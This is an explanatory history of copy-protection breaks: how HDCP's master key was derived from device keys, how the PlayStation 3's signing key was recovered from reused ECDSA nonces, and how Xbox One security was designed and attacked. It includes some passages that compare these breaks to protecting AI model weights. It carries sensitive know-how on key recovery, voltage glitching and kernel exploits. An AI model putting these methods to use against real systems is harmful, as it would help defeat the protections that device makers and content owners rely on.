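Felten was simplifying a result from 2001. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, showed that a desktop computer can recover the master key from forty suitable device keys within seconds.

Crosby and colleagues did not know how the authority generated its keys, and they did not need to. The specification required any player and any screen to reach the same total by adding selected entries from their private vectors. Crosby and colleagues proved that this requirement alone makes the relation between public numbers and private vectors linear, so some 40-by-40 matrix must describe it. Keeping the key-generation method secret therefore could not protect the scheme.

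Forty keys are enough only if none of their equations is redundant. Crosby and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of each size and found forty keys with no redundant equations in 29.5% of sets of 40, 94% of sets of 44, and 99.9% of sets of 50. Since every device's public number is available on request, an attacker can check whether a collection of devices is sufficient before opening them.

The authors wrote that an attacker could obtain the keys by reverse engineering forty software video players, opening forty devices, or becoming a licensee. Licensees could buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, and in the authors' words, the authority was selling "a large portion of its master secret" to every customer.

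The licence allowed the authority to revoke a public number if the matching private vector had leaked, or if the US National Security Agency requested it. Revocation works against a single stolen key, but not against somebody with the matrix, who can compute the private vector for any of about 138 billion valid public numbers and replace each number that the authority blocks. Blocking all of them would also block every genuine device. Crosby and colleagues described an attack that is even harder to stop by revocation, in which a fake screen repeats the player's own public number back to it. The attack assumed that the authority used the same rule for players' and screens' keys.

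The authority could have signed the public numbers, so that a player would reject any number without a valid signature. Crosby and colleagues calculated that this would help very little. Signatures would stop an attacker from inventing new devices, but anyone with the matrix could still use the public numbers on the cable to work out the private vectors of two genuine devices, decrypt their traffic and clone either of them.

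The weakness came from a limit on cost. HDCP's designers told Crosby and colleagues that the scheme had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic switching elements of a chip. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard cryptography would need just under 30,000. In Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, Felten compared HDCP with offline Diffie-Hellman, a well-known algorithm that has the same structure but combines the numbers in a way that nobody can practically reverse. He thought the designers probably knew what they wanted but did not have enough gates for it. The danger of colluding users was already known in 1984, when Rolf Blom published a very similar scheme and tried to maximise the number of colluding users needed to break it.

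Several people found the flaw independently within months. *Apparent HDCP authentication protocol weaknesses* (Crosby 2001) was the first public note, dated 9 May, less than fifteen months after version 1.00. Keith Irwin published similar attacks in July. Niels Ferguson said he had found weaknesses but withheld them because of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Crosby later called his discovery a "20-minute straightforward application of 40-year-old math" and said he did not expect to analyse any more such schemes while the Act remained unchanged.

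The film industry went ahead with HDCP anyway. Intel and Digital Content Protection knew about the problem because they had commented on the 2001 paper. American regulators approved HDCP for set-top boxes in 2004. Felten noted in 2006 that the paper had not changed Hollywood's plans, and he considered it virtually certain that somebody would publish the 1,600 numbers within a few years.

### September 2010

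The matrix appeared on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, on 13 September 2010, with instructions for turning it into device keys. Intel confirmed three days later that it was genuine. Its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, told Prince (2010, *Intel Investigating HDCP Master Key Exposure*) that the company was investigating how somebody might have obtained or determined the matrix.

HDCP's master key became public ten years and seven months after version 1.00. The break was permanent because nobody could change the key arithmetic in the players and televisions already sold. Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* that HDCP had lost both of its guarantees. An eavesdropper could now decrypt the signal, and an unlicensed manufacturer could give its products valid keys.

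Intel did not expect the leak to change much. Waldrop argued that building the scheme into a chip would be difficult and costly for an attacker, and that Intel could sue anyone who sold such a device. According to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*, he also said Intel did not believe anyone could use the key in software.

Less than two weeks later, Rob Johnson and Mikhail Rubnich of Stony Brook University released a software version of HDCP. Help Net Security's *HDCP encryption/decryption code released* gives its speed as about 180 frames of 640 by 480 pixels per second on a single 2.33 GHz processor core. That equals about 27 full high-definition frames per second, so a computer with several cores could keep up with ordinary video. Mason (2010) reported the work as a direct answer to Intel's assurance. A PC still needed hardware to capture the encrypted signal from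 the cable.

### Where the master key came from

For fourteen years nobody publicly explained how the matrix had reached Pastebin. An insider leak was an obvious possibility, and a reader of Felten's blog had pointed out in 2006 that one employee of one licensee could leak forty keys. In December 2024 two hackers who call themselves segher and Wanda gave a different explanation at 38C3, a hacker congress in Germany. The talk's abstract, 38C3's *The master key* (2024), says the group derived the key in 2010 from public sources and "a bunch of cheapish hardware", and made money in the process.

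*The Master Key* (segher and Wanda, 2024) reports that segher came across a device key in a published firmware update and then found more in other updates, seven to nine in all. He needed more than thirty others. The group considered buying Mac laptops but could not easily get the keys out of them, so it turned to graphics cards.

Wanda had been reverse engineering Nvidia's chips for an open-source driver. These cards stored their HDCP key in encrypted form, and a small security processor on the graphics chip decrypted it at start-up. The encryption was not tied to the individual card. Ordinary programs could not read the processor's stored secrets, but they could combine a secret with other values and see whether a later check succeeded. Each test revealed a little of the secret, much as the byte-by-byte comparison on the Xbox 360 had. The flaws existed only in the first version of the security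 processor, which Nvidia used in three chips and had already replaced with a better one before the group looked at it.

A colleague known as Bushing then bought about 45 of these cards from Newegg, an online retailer. The group extracted the keys and returned the cards. The price had risen by then, and Newegg refunded the higher price, so the group made a profit.

Many matrices fit the same keys, and segher worried that his solution might show which devices he had used, so he filled the undetermined parts with random numbers. The group offered the result to WikiLeaks and, when WikiLeaks declined it, posted it anonymously.

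The speakers offered no outside confirmation of their account, but several details fit other evidence. By the 2001 calculation, 45 random keys have a 94% to 98% chance of being enough, so the group bought about as many cards as it needed. Anyone with one of the old graphics chips can test the flaws Wanda described. The slides also give the starting value of the random number generator, which might let an outsider check whether the filler in the published matrix matches. And segher had the skills, since he also helped recover Sony's signing key for the PlayStation 3. The evidence makes the account plausible and shows that the group would not have needed an insider, but it does not rule out that someone else had already derived the key.

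If the account is true, the attackers did not need access to Digital Content Protection's copy of the master key. The company relied on hundreds of licensees to hide their device keys, and the group could target whichever products hid them worst. Attackers could likewise target the least secure site if model weights were protected by keys shared across many sites.

### Decryption for 200 euros

The claim that using the key would be difficult and costly lasted about a year. In November 2011 Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011) announced that Tim Güneysu and a final-year student, Benno Lomb, had built a working decryption device for Lomb's degree thesis. They used a commercial development board with a programmable chip and HDMI connectors, and the materials cost about 200 euros. The board sat between a Blu-ray player and a screen, decrypted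 the signal and sent it unprotected to a second screen. Neither the player nor the first screen detected the board.

Güneysu said the aim was to measure the true cost of defeating HDCP, and that pirates would have little use for the device because they had simpler methods. He was more concerned about government and military systems that relied on HDCP for confidentiality.

The following month Andrew Huang, who had extracted the first Xbox's key, presented another device in bunniestudios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*. The device displays the viewer's own text, such as Twitter messages, over a protected film. It reads the two public numbers from the cable, uses the matrix to compute the private vectors, derives the shared key from them, and replaces selected pixels with its own encrypted ones. The screen cannot detect this because HDCP does not verify the picture. High-definition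 cables produce many small errors that viewers do not notice, and a strict check would have required better, more expensive cables.

Huang's device never decrypts the film, so he argued that it does not violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The device was on public sale and used the master key for something other than copying, which he hoped would make it harder for prosecutors to treat possession of the key as evidence of piracy.

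### The redesign and its own mistakes

Digital Content Protection had begun replacing the key scheme before the leak. The *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification Rev2 0* was online by April 2009. Version 2 replaces the custom arithmetic with standard cryptography. Each receiving device has its own RSA key pair and a certificate signed by the authority, and the player checks the signature and a revocation list before it sends anything. Extracting the keys of forty televisions no longer helps an attacker forge another, because that would take the authority's signing key, which no television contains.

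In August 2012 the cryptographer Matthew Green published a post describing two flaws in HDCP 2.1. He took it down for three weeks so that manufacturers could respond, then restored it as *Reposted* (Cryptography Engineering, 2012). The more serious flaw was in a feature that saves time when two devices reconnect. The devices keep the secret from their first connection, but some televisions have no safe place to store it, so they encrypt it with an internal key and have the player store the result.

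The encryption combines the secret with a mask, and applying the same mask again removes it. The mask depends on the television's internal key and on a number that the player chooses. Version 2.1 did not check who the player was, so an attacker could pose as one, reuse a number from an earlier connection and get the television to undo its own encryption. With the recovered secret, the attacker could decrypt recordings of that connection. Martin Kaiser confirmed the flaw on a Samsung television and a Galaxy S II phone.

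The second flaw was in a test of distance. A receiver has to answer a challenge within 7 milliseconds, which is meant to stop people from relaying the signal over the internet. A second version of the test, for slow devices, let the receiver prepare its answer before the clock started. The player and receiver agreed on a version through messages that neither verified. An attacker between them could therefore make the player use the slow version and the receiver the fast one, and get the answer from a distant receiver before the clock started. Alon Ziv had found this problem earlier. Green already had a low opinion of the feature.

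Digital Content Protection fixed both flaws in version 2.2, although Green said the changes would help "at least in new devices". His attack on the stored secret worked on one pair of devices at a time, whereas the 2010 matrix made it possible to decrypt every connection that used version 1. He blamed the designers for inventing their own protocol when a standard one would have done most of the job. Crosby and colleagues had made a similar criticism eleven years earlier.

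The redesign also did not help people who kept their old equipment. Paul Kocher, chief scientist at Cryptography Research, told Cablefax in 2010 that set-top boxes would have to support the broken version for as long as existing televisions remained in use. An attacker could simply connect a device that posed as an old television. Güneysu expected the same problem to last for years.

### Whether the leak changed piracy

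Pirates had little reason to copy films from the cable. Uncompressed high-definition video at 24 frames per second takes about 150 megabytes per second, or more than a terabyte for a two-hour film. The pirate would then have to compress it again, losing some quality. The disc contains the studio's compressed version, and hackers had been breaking Blu-ray encryption well before 2010.

People who wanted the signal from the cable could already get it without the master key. The forum post *HDCP 'master key' supposedly released, unlocks HDTV copy protection permanently*, which quotes Engadget's report from the week of the leak, names two products then on sale that removed HDCP. A reply to hajj_3 (2010), in *HDCP Master key just cracked?*, describes how to do this with a licensed receiver chip. The chip contains a genuine device key and decrypts the signal as it would in a television, and a second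 chip sends the result on without protection. The authority could in principle revoke such a product's key, but with the master key its maker could generate a new one each time.

Kocher expected no large effect on piracy in the near future, though he thought somebody would build a capture device within a few years. Felten also expected the effect on consumers to be minor. He regarded HDCP mainly as a way for the industry to control which products manufacturers could sell, and he expected manufacturers to keep buying licences. Intel, which developed HDCP, made a similar prediction. All three made their forecasts within days of the leak, and none measured copying before and after it.

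The leak could matter more for films not yet on disc. In May 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission had allowed studios to rely on protected outputs when they released films to homes early. Techdirt's *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key Is Out* pointed out that the leak, four months later, undermined that decision. Viewers of these early releases had no disc to copy, so the encrypted cable was one of the few barriers to copying them.

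## The PlayStation 3 and its signing key, 2006 to 2011

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in November 2006. Like the Xbox 360, released a year earlier, it started from code inside the processor, gave each console its own keys and ran a hypervisor. Its security held for more than three years. During 2010 attackers got past one layer after another, and in December they announced that they could sign software as Sony. They had calculated the signing key, which no console had ever contained, from signatures that Sony had made carelessly.

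### An isolated core, a hypervisor and Linux

The fullest public account of the design is the talk in which the hacking group fail0verflow announced the break. The slides are *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), and the transcript is *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (Bushing, Sven and colleagues, 2010).

The processor, IBM's Cell, combined a main core with eight smaller ones, each with its own memory. The main core could normally stop a small core, inspect it and read its memory, but not when the small core was in isolation mode. In that mode, the hardware loaded an encrypted program into the small core, decrypted and verified it, and closed off the memory except for a small window for exchanging data. Sony used isolated cores to decrypt and check its software, so even an attacker who controlled the main core should not have been able to read the keys.

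The main core ran the hypervisor, the operating system's kernel above it, and the games above that. At start-up, small programs called loaders, each running on an isolated core, decrypted and verified the larger programs. The slides list which stages Sony could update and which ones, according to its own specification, it could revoke old versions of.

| Stage | Job | Sony could update it | Sony could revoke old versions |
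|---|---|---|---|
| bootldr | Starts lv0 | No | No |
| lv0 | Starts the hypervisor's loading | Yes | No |
| metldr | Starts all the other loaders | No | No |
| lv1ldr | Decrypts the hypervisor | Yes | No |
| lv1 | Hypervisor | Yes | No |
| lv2ldr | Decrypts the kernel | Yes | No |
| lv2 | Kernel | Yes | Yes |
| appldr | Decrypts games | Yes | Yes |

Unlike the Xbox 360, the PlayStation 3 did not encrypt its main memory and had no fuses to stop owners from returning to old software. It encrypted the hard disk, but it used the same key in the same way for every sector and never checked the decrypted data. So an owner could copy any encrypted block over part of a film file, open the film, and let the console decrypt the block.

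Unlike Microsoft, Sony let owners install Linux through an official menu option, and it sponsored a version of Linux for the console. Linux ran above the hypervisor, which blocked its access to the graphics chip. Some users found a way to use the 3D hardware anyway, and Sony closed it with an update. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without the Linux option, citing cost. fail0verflow later ran Linux on the slim model without major changes and did not believe Sony's explanation.

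### Hotz's glitch against the hypervisor

George Hotz, already known for unlocking the iPhone, announced in January 2010 that he could read and write all of the PlayStation 3's memory and control its hypervisor. His blog post, quoted in Slashdot's *PS3 Hacked?*, said the console had lasted "3 years, 2 months, 11 days" and called it a pretty secure system. Slashdot's *PlayStation 3 Hack Released Online* reports that the work took five weeks. According to The Register (2010), he turned to hardware after finding software approaches alone insufficient, and at first he withheld the details so that Sony could not respond.

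Hotz attacked the hypervisor from Linux, which could request blocks of memory and return them. The hypervisor kept a table of the blocks Linux could use and deleted a block's entry when Linux returned it. Hotz sent an electrical pulse into the memory connection during a deletion, so the deletion failed. The hypervisor then treated the block as free, but Linux could still read and write it. Next, he had the hypervisor create a new set of access tables. If it put them in that block, Linux could edit its own permissions and give itself access to the hypervisor's memory.

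Security researcher Nate Lawson, who analysed the code, explained in Threatpost's *Inside the PlayStation 3 Exploit* that the pulse did not need precise timing, because hardware tolerates some disturbance and an attacker can usually repeat the attempt until it works. He thought somebody might build the attack into a modchip, but that people would more likely study the hypervisor's code and find a software bug that ordinary owners could use. fail0verflow's speakers, who had attacked the Nintendo Wii's memory connection in a similar way, found Hotz's attack unreliable and its hardware annoying to use. They credited the Xbox 360's memory encryption and checksums with preventing many attacks of this kind.

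Control of the hypervisor did not immediately make it possible to copy games. *How the Playstation 3 Hypervisor Was Hacked*, a longer extract from Lawson's analysis reposted by djtechnocrat (2010), explains that each disc held a decryption key in a special area, and that the drive read this key and passed it to the hypervisor. A pirate still had to capture the key or make the console decrypt the game, and then remove any protection inside the game. The isolated cores remained closed even to the hypervisor.

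Hotz released his code on 26 January. Engadget's *PlayStation 3 exploit released, hackers rejoice* (2010) reports that he had tested it on only one version of the system software, though he expected it to work on the others. The release publicly broke the console's security, but few owners could use the code.

### Sony removes Linux

Two months later, Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) announced that from 1 April an update would disable the Linux option on older consoles too, citing security concerns. Owners could refuse the update, but they would lose access to the PlayStation Network and to games and Blu-ray discs that required the new version. Those who accepted it lost access to the data in their Linux partition.

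The update removed the ability to run Linux, which Hotz had used in his attack and which some people had bought the console for. A commenter under the announcement reported that Amazon had refunded one owner £84, about a fifth of the price, after he cited European consumer law. fail0verflow argued that Sony had chosen the worst people to annoy, because many console Linux users were hackers.

### The USB device that ran copied games

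In August 2010 a company called OzMods announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let the console run copied games and unapproved programs. In *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010), Steil, of the Xbox Linux Project, describes it as the first case he knew of in which a company hacked a system before anyone else. Usually hobbyists developed a hack and companies sold it, but this time hobbyists copied the company's product and moved the code to other devices. fail0verflow's speakers said they didn't know who had developed PSJailbreak.

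PSJailbreak exploited a bug in the kernel. When someone plugs in a USB device, the console reads the first bytes of the device's description to learn its length, then reads the whole description. PSJailbreak gave a different length the second time. The kernel did not compare the two lengths, and with some preparation by the attacker, it wrote past the end of its buffer and over a pointer to one of its own functions. When the kernel later used that pointer, it ran the attacker's code.

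The hypervisor and the isolated cores had not failed, but neither stopped an attacker who controlled the kernel from altering it to load games from the hard disk. No other part of the console checked for this. Unlike the Xbox 360's hypervisor, Sony's made any memory executable on request, without checking a signature. According to fail0verflow, its designers had built it to run several operating systems side by side, not to enforce security.

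Sony fixed the USB bug with an update, but hackers found a way to reinstall older software. Sony's repair centres put consoles into service mode with a special USB device, which the console recognised by a shared secret. Since the console had to store that secret, hackers who controlled the kernel could read it and make their own service devices. They combined these with a leaked Sony program that reinstalled the system software without checking whether it was older than the version already installed.

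fail0verflow used the USB bug for a program that replaced Sony's kernel with Linux, and this program worked on the slim model too. It also let a PC control the console remotely, so the group could test the rest of the security system quickly.

### Getting the keys out of the isolated core

Sony encrypted all its software, which made it hard to search the code for bugs. But the isolated core decrypted whatever the kernel sent it, without checking the purpose. Once fail0verflow controlled the kernel, the group used the core to get readable copies of Sony's programs without needing the keys. Encrypted model weights would be exposed in the same way if a sealed processor decrypted them for any software that requested it.

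The group still wanted the keys, and it found them through the revocation system. The console stored a signed list of revoked software. The kernel loader copied this list into its private memory before checking the signature, so that nobody could alter the list between the check and its use. But it read the list's length from the list itself and set no limit. The group used an overlong list to overwrite the loader's code with code that ran inside the isolated core and sent out the decryption keys.

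Sony could update the loader that contained this bug, but revocation did not reliably stop old loaders from running. At start-up the console read its programs from the flash chip and ran them, then read them again to verify them. Attackers who controlled what the chip returned could supply an old version for the first reading and the current version for the second. bushing and colleagues concluded that the chain of trust was broken for every console already sold. In the programme entry for their talk, bushing, marcan and sven (2010) put sales at over 35 million.

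### Two signatures with the same random number

With the decryption keys, fail0verflow could read the signatures inside Sony's encrypted files. Sony used a standard method, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm (ECDSA). The signer has a private key, *k*, and chooses a new secret random number, *m*, for every signature. The software's fingerprint is *e*, and *G* is a public point on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. The signature consists of two numbers, *R* and *S*.

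R = (mG)ₓ

S = (e + kR) / m

The first equation means adding *G* to itself *m* times and taking the horizontal coordinate of the result. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate *m* from *R*. The second equation uses ordinary arithmetic, except that every result is a remainder after division by a large prime number.

Anyone with the signed file knows *e*, *R* and *S*, so the second equation has two unknowns, *m* and *k*, and cannot determine both. A second signature adds another equation, but a signer who follows the rules also uses a new *m*, which leaves three unknowns and only two equations.

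Sony used the same *m* every time. *R* depends on nothing else that changes, so it was the same too, and anyone comparing two signatures could see the repetition. For two programs with fingerprints e₁ and e₂, the signatures are

S₁ = (e₁ + kR) / m and S₂ = (e₂ + kR) / m.

Subtracting one from the other cancels the part that contains the private key:

S₁ − S₂ = (e₁ − e₂) / m, so m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂).

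With *m* known, the first signature has only one unknown left:

k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R.

As an example with small numbers, suppose the private key is 7, the repeated random number is 4, *R* is 5 and the prime is 101. A real *R* would come from the curve, but its value doesn't affect the method. The numbers below are all less than the prime, so none needs to be reduced to a remainder.

| | Fingerprint | Calculation at the signer | Published signature |
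|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 13 | (13 + 7 × 5) / 4 = 12 | R = 5, S = 12 |
| Program 2 | 1 | (1 + 7 × 5) / 4 = 9 | R = 5, S = 9 |

An outsider who has only Program 1 knows that 12*m* = 13 + 5*k*, which is not enough to find the private key *k*. A key of 7 fits if *m* is 4, a key of 19 fits if *m* is 9, and almost any other key has a matching *m*. With Program 2 as well, the outsider can work out *m*, because the fingerprints differ by 12 and the values of *S* by 3, so *m* is 12 / 3 = 4. The private key is then (4 × 12 − 13) / 5 = 35 / 5 = 7. The outsider can now sign anything, and consoles will accept the signatures as genuine.

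The real numbers are far larger, but the calculation takes the same few steps. segher presented this part of the talk, and the speaker's biography for his later HDCP talk with Wanda credits him with the idea. The group also showed how it signed updates for its own Wii software. Its program read 30 new random bytes for each signature and stopped if it did not get them.

Consoles never had *k* or *m*, because Sony chose *m* and made the signatures on its own premises. Attackers needed the console's weaknesses only because Sony had also encrypted the files containing the signatures. A better chip would have delayed them but not removed the mistake, since the signatures had already shipped with Sony's software. Sony's record with signatures was already poor. *Viva la Vita Vida*, Team Molecule's later presentation on Sony's handheld Vita, points out that the first software for the PlayStation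 Portable did not check signatures at all.

### What the keys allowed

By its talk on 29 December 2010, fail0verflow had the private keys for the kernel, the revocation list and software packages, among others. It still lacked the keys for the hypervisor and games because it had not decrypted the loaders that checked them. A speaker said that signing games would probably be possible eventually, but that the group did not plan to work on it.

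Within days, Hotz went further and published the key for metldr, the program that starts all the other loaders. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) called it the root key, and it could sign any code so that the console accepted it as Sony's. In his post, Hotz also invited console makers who wanted their next machine to be secure to contact him.

Sony could not replace metldr on consoles it had already sold. The factory had encrypted it with a key specific to each console, and fail0verflow's speakers said this was why an update could not change it. Sony could write new loaders with new public keys, but metldr would still accept loaders signed with the old key, so an owner who could rewrite the flash chip could install other loaders. Sony also could not stop accepting old signatures, because the games people had already bought carried them. This permanent break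 came about four years and seven weeks after launch.

For almost two years after it lost the signing key, Sony still had some influence over owners who wanted to play new games, because it could require new system software for those games and keep modified consoles off its network. A reader of Schneier on Security (2012) thought this had severely limited the use of the earlier hacks. By then the keys to lv0 had leaked, and according to Good Enough Security's *How the PS3 LV0 key was (probably) hacked* (2012), they let makers of unofficial system software decrypt any future update. According to the same reader, lv0 was the last layer of encryption Sony could change remotely.

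### Sony v. Hotz

In January 2011 Sony asked a court for a temporary restraining order against Hotz and other PlayStation 3 hackers, as Graft (2011) reports in *Sony, Hotz Settle PS3 Hacking Lawsuit*. Sony accused Hotz of breaking federal law by publishing information about the console's security, along with software to bypass it. The federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction requiring him to take the material down. Hotz denied wrongdoing and argued that the court had no jurisdiction over him.

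The parties settled before the court decided that point. According to Sony's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011), a joint statement dated 11 April, they had agreed in principle on 31 March, and Hotz accepted a permanent injunction. eWeek reports that the injunction required him to stop sharing the code and give up "unauthorized access to any Sony product", and that Sony dropped the lawsuit in exchange. According to Graft, the action against fail0verflow was also dismissed.

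The settlement left open whether publishing the key was illegal, and it could not make the key secret again. The Next Web's *Sony Settles Case with PS3 Hacker Geohot* (2011) notes that many people considered the removal of his postings futile because the methods had already spread across the internet. At most, the case gave Sony a way to deter anyone who later found something similar.

### Whether Linux protected the console

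Steil, a guest in fail0verflow's talk, argued that people eventually hack any device that does not let them run Linux. He thought the PlayStation 3 survived so long because it already ran Linux, which removed skilled hobbyists' main reason for attacking it. He said copying was usually a side effect of hacks that people had developed for Linux or for "homebrew" (programs written by hobbyists). He supported this with a table.

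| Device | Year | Time to hack | Purpose | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | Unknown | Piracy | None listed |
| dbox2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | 3 months | Linux | Pay-TV decoding |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | Piracy |
| iPod | 2001 | Under 12 months | Linux | None listed |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
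| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | Leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years, or 12 months after it was closed | Homebrew, piracy | Piracy |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux | Piracy |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks | Linux | Piracy |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | Homebrew, unlocking from the phone network | Piracy |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | Homebrew | Piracy |

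Counting from when Sony stopped offering Linux on new consoles, the PlayStation 3 went unhacked for about as long as the Xbox 360, which Steil considered similarly secure. In his post, he wrote that the PlayStation 3 might never have been hacked if Sony had not removed Linux. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reports that the attackers, fail0verflow, gave the loss of Linux as their motive.

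That is good evidence about one group, but the table can't show that openness to Linux protected the console. Steil conceded during the talk that correlation is not causation. The devices also differ in price, popularity and quality of security, and he used these differences to explain cases that didn't fit the pattern. He thought the GameCube lasted a year despite weak protection because hackers were busy with the Xbox, and that devices were being hacked sooner simply because more people had become interested in hacking.

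Several entries depend on what he chose to count. The table leaves out the altered drive firmware that ran copied games on the Xbox 360 in 2006, which readers of his post saw as proof that piracy came first. One defender replied that it was a separate hack and could have its own row. The table lists piracy as the purpose for the PlayStation 2, which officially supported Linux. The PlayStation 3's 12 months run from the slim model of September 2009 to the USB device of August 2010. Counting from April 2010, when Sony removed Linux from older consoles, gives four months. Counting to fail0verflow's talk instead gives eight months from the removal of Linux, or fifteen from the slim model.

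PSJailbreak is also hard to fit into the argument. It was a commercial product for people who wanted copied games, and Steil accepted that piracy seemed to be a key motivation. Hotz fits better because he started after the slim model came out, but he attacked the hypervisor from inside Linux. Sony's openness certainly made such an attack easier, though it may also have made it less tempting. Microsoft's later developer mode for the Xbox One is another case, with many of the same differences between platforms.

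Allowing Linux probably satisfied some capable people who only wanted to use the hardware, which may have given Sony more time. It would not have satisfied an attacker who wanted the protected content itself, as a customer trying to copy a model's weights would.

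## The Xbox One, PlayStation 4 and PlayStation 5, 2013 to 2026

Microsoft and Sony released the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 a week apart in November 2013, both built around custom AMD chips. By 2017 hackers had published an exploit for the PlayStation 4's kernel. The Xbox One had no comparable exploit until 2024, and the first attack on its boot ROM came in March 2026. Their similar hardware and launch dates make the two consoles more useful than most for judging how much good design contributes to long-lasting security.

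### The owner as attacker

Tony Chen worked on Xbox security from 2011 and, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*, designed the Xbox One's protection with Microsoft's hardware team and AMD. In October 2019 he explained its threat model (the attackers and attacks the design had to withstand) at a conference in Redmond. The firmware company 3mdeb, whose founder also spoke there, summarised the talk in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1*.

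Chen's team assumed that the console's owner would attack it with software and hardware tools to play copied games or cheat online. Because an owner can replace any part on the circuit board with an imitation, the team trusted only the main chip and treated everything the chip read from the flash chip, hard disk, optical drive or main memory as possibly forged. It also assumed that attackers would probe every pin. On the Xbox 360, Microsoft had relied on the disc drive's firmware and checked the integrity of only a small part of memory, and attackers exploited both.

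Microsoft's threat model for the Xbox One excluded attacks that alter the main chip, because of their cost. The chip had 28-nanometre features, and altering a chip at that scale takes equipment that semiconductor makers use for debugging. Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that a player would be better off buying the games.

Microsoft's target is a minimum price per console for an attack. Microsoft would still miss it badly if an attack took a year to discover but other people could then repeat it with a cheap add-on chip, as they did with the reset glitch on the Xbox 360. An attack that needed a laboratory for each console would not matter to Microsoft, however well it worked.

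Chen apparently knew of one such attack. According to 3mdeb, he described a group that bought several Xboxes, stripped the chip layer by layer and planned where to drill to destroy the parts that enforced its security. 3mdeb writes that the group succeeded, but does not identify the group or the model of console. In the same year, Chen said that hackers had not cracked the Xbox One to enable piracy. Both statements can be true, since nobody could sell players an attack like that. The Xbox One's reputation for security is based on the absence of piracy, which does not show that its chip is safe from a well-equipped group.

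### Keys for one stage at a time

The design put a small security processor on the main chip. The processor controls start-up, uses fuses to reject outdated software, and records a fingerprint of each program in the chain of trust before that program runs.

Each stage of the start-up gets only the keys it needs and loses them when it finishes. 3mdeb gives the example of a global key that protects the first program after the boot ROM. Only the boot ROM can use this key, and the hardware then blocks access to it until the console restarts. An attacker who takes over a later program therefore can't use the earlier keys. On the PlayStation 3, by contrast, an attacker who controlled the kernel could have the isolated core decrypt Sony's programs at any time.

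Updates also replace old keys. According to the abstract of Markus Gaasedelen's talk at RE//verse, Microsoft signed and protected the kernel, the hypervisor and the other layers separately, and tied them to a tree of keys that changes from version to version. An attacker who breaks one version can read it, but does not get the keys to decrypt the next update or run newer games. On the PlayStation 3, Sony lost the ability to keep attackers out of new updates when the lv0 keys leaked.

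Microsoft applied the same caution to stored data. The operating system's files come from a signed image that the console checks and never modifies, and an update replaces the whole image. The partition that programs can write to starts out empty. A restart therefore returns the console to a known state, and an attacker has to repeat an exploit each time, whereas the doctored font on the first Xbox survived every restart. When the console loads a game, the main chip decrypts it and re-encrypts it with a different key before writing it to memory, so recording the memory traffic does not reveal the game.

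### Developer mode and the 2024 exploit

The Xbox One runs apps and games in separate virtual machines above a hypervisor. Microsoft let owners switch an ordinary console into a developer mode and run their own programs, including emulators of older consoles, in the apps' virtual machine. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* recalls a Microsoft developer saying this was meant to reduce hacking by splitting the community. Hobbyists would have what they wanted, so pirates would have to work without their help.

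In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit for the Xbox One and its successors, the Xbox Series X and S. It started from Game Script, an app in Microsoft's store, and used a kernel flaw to take over the virtual machine that runs apps. De Meo, in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, reports that one of the developers said it was not a jailbreak, because it gave owners control of the same environment that developer mode already opened. The exploit did not let them play pirated games, which run in another virtual machine.

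The flaw affected three versions of the system software, according to *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024), a post by Xbox One Research, a group that documents the console. Microsoft fixed the flaw in the next version, removed Game Script from the store and blocked it on consoles. By 13 August, less than a month after the exploit's release, updated consoles were no longer vulnerable.

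Xbox One Research also found a weakness that matters more for keeping content confidential. A bug in *Warhammer: Vermintide 2* let an owner run code inside the games' virtual machine. From there, the group could open other games that the console had a licence for and copy their decrypted files. A later software version blocked this method, apparently by allowing only one game to be open at a time. The group got around this by closing *Vermintide 2*'s files while the program was still running, so that another game could be opened.

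The copies did not make the console accept pirated games, so Microsoft's claim about piracy still held. But the games had left the console in readable form, and extracting them had not involved the hypervisor, the kernel's signatures or the boot ROM. The code that read the games ran where the console had to decrypt them anyway. A publisher's loss was limited, but the owner of a file that is valuable in itself would have lost everything.

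Collateral Damage let owners of retail consoles run unapproved code, so on a strict reading it counts as a public break of the Xbox One. It came ten years and eight months after launch, and developer mode made it much less useful than most public breaks.

### Bliss

Gaasedelen's attack, which he called Bliss, targeted the security processor's boot ROM, the only software that Microsoft could not replace. The ROM is about 64 KB, including about 19 KB of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering. It requires two different kinds of signature on the next program, detects errors in the instructions it reads and adds random delays. Microsoft had also turned off the debugging outputs that helped attackers time the reset glitch on the Xbox 360. A Hacker News commenter points out that Bliss did not depend on any software bug in the boot ROM.

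Gaasedelen used side channels to find out when to pull down the supply voltage. The chip's power use, its reading of the fuses and its traffic with the flash chip all gave faint signs of how far the start-up had got. He then restarted the console automatically between 100,000 and several million times, trying the voltage drop at different moments.

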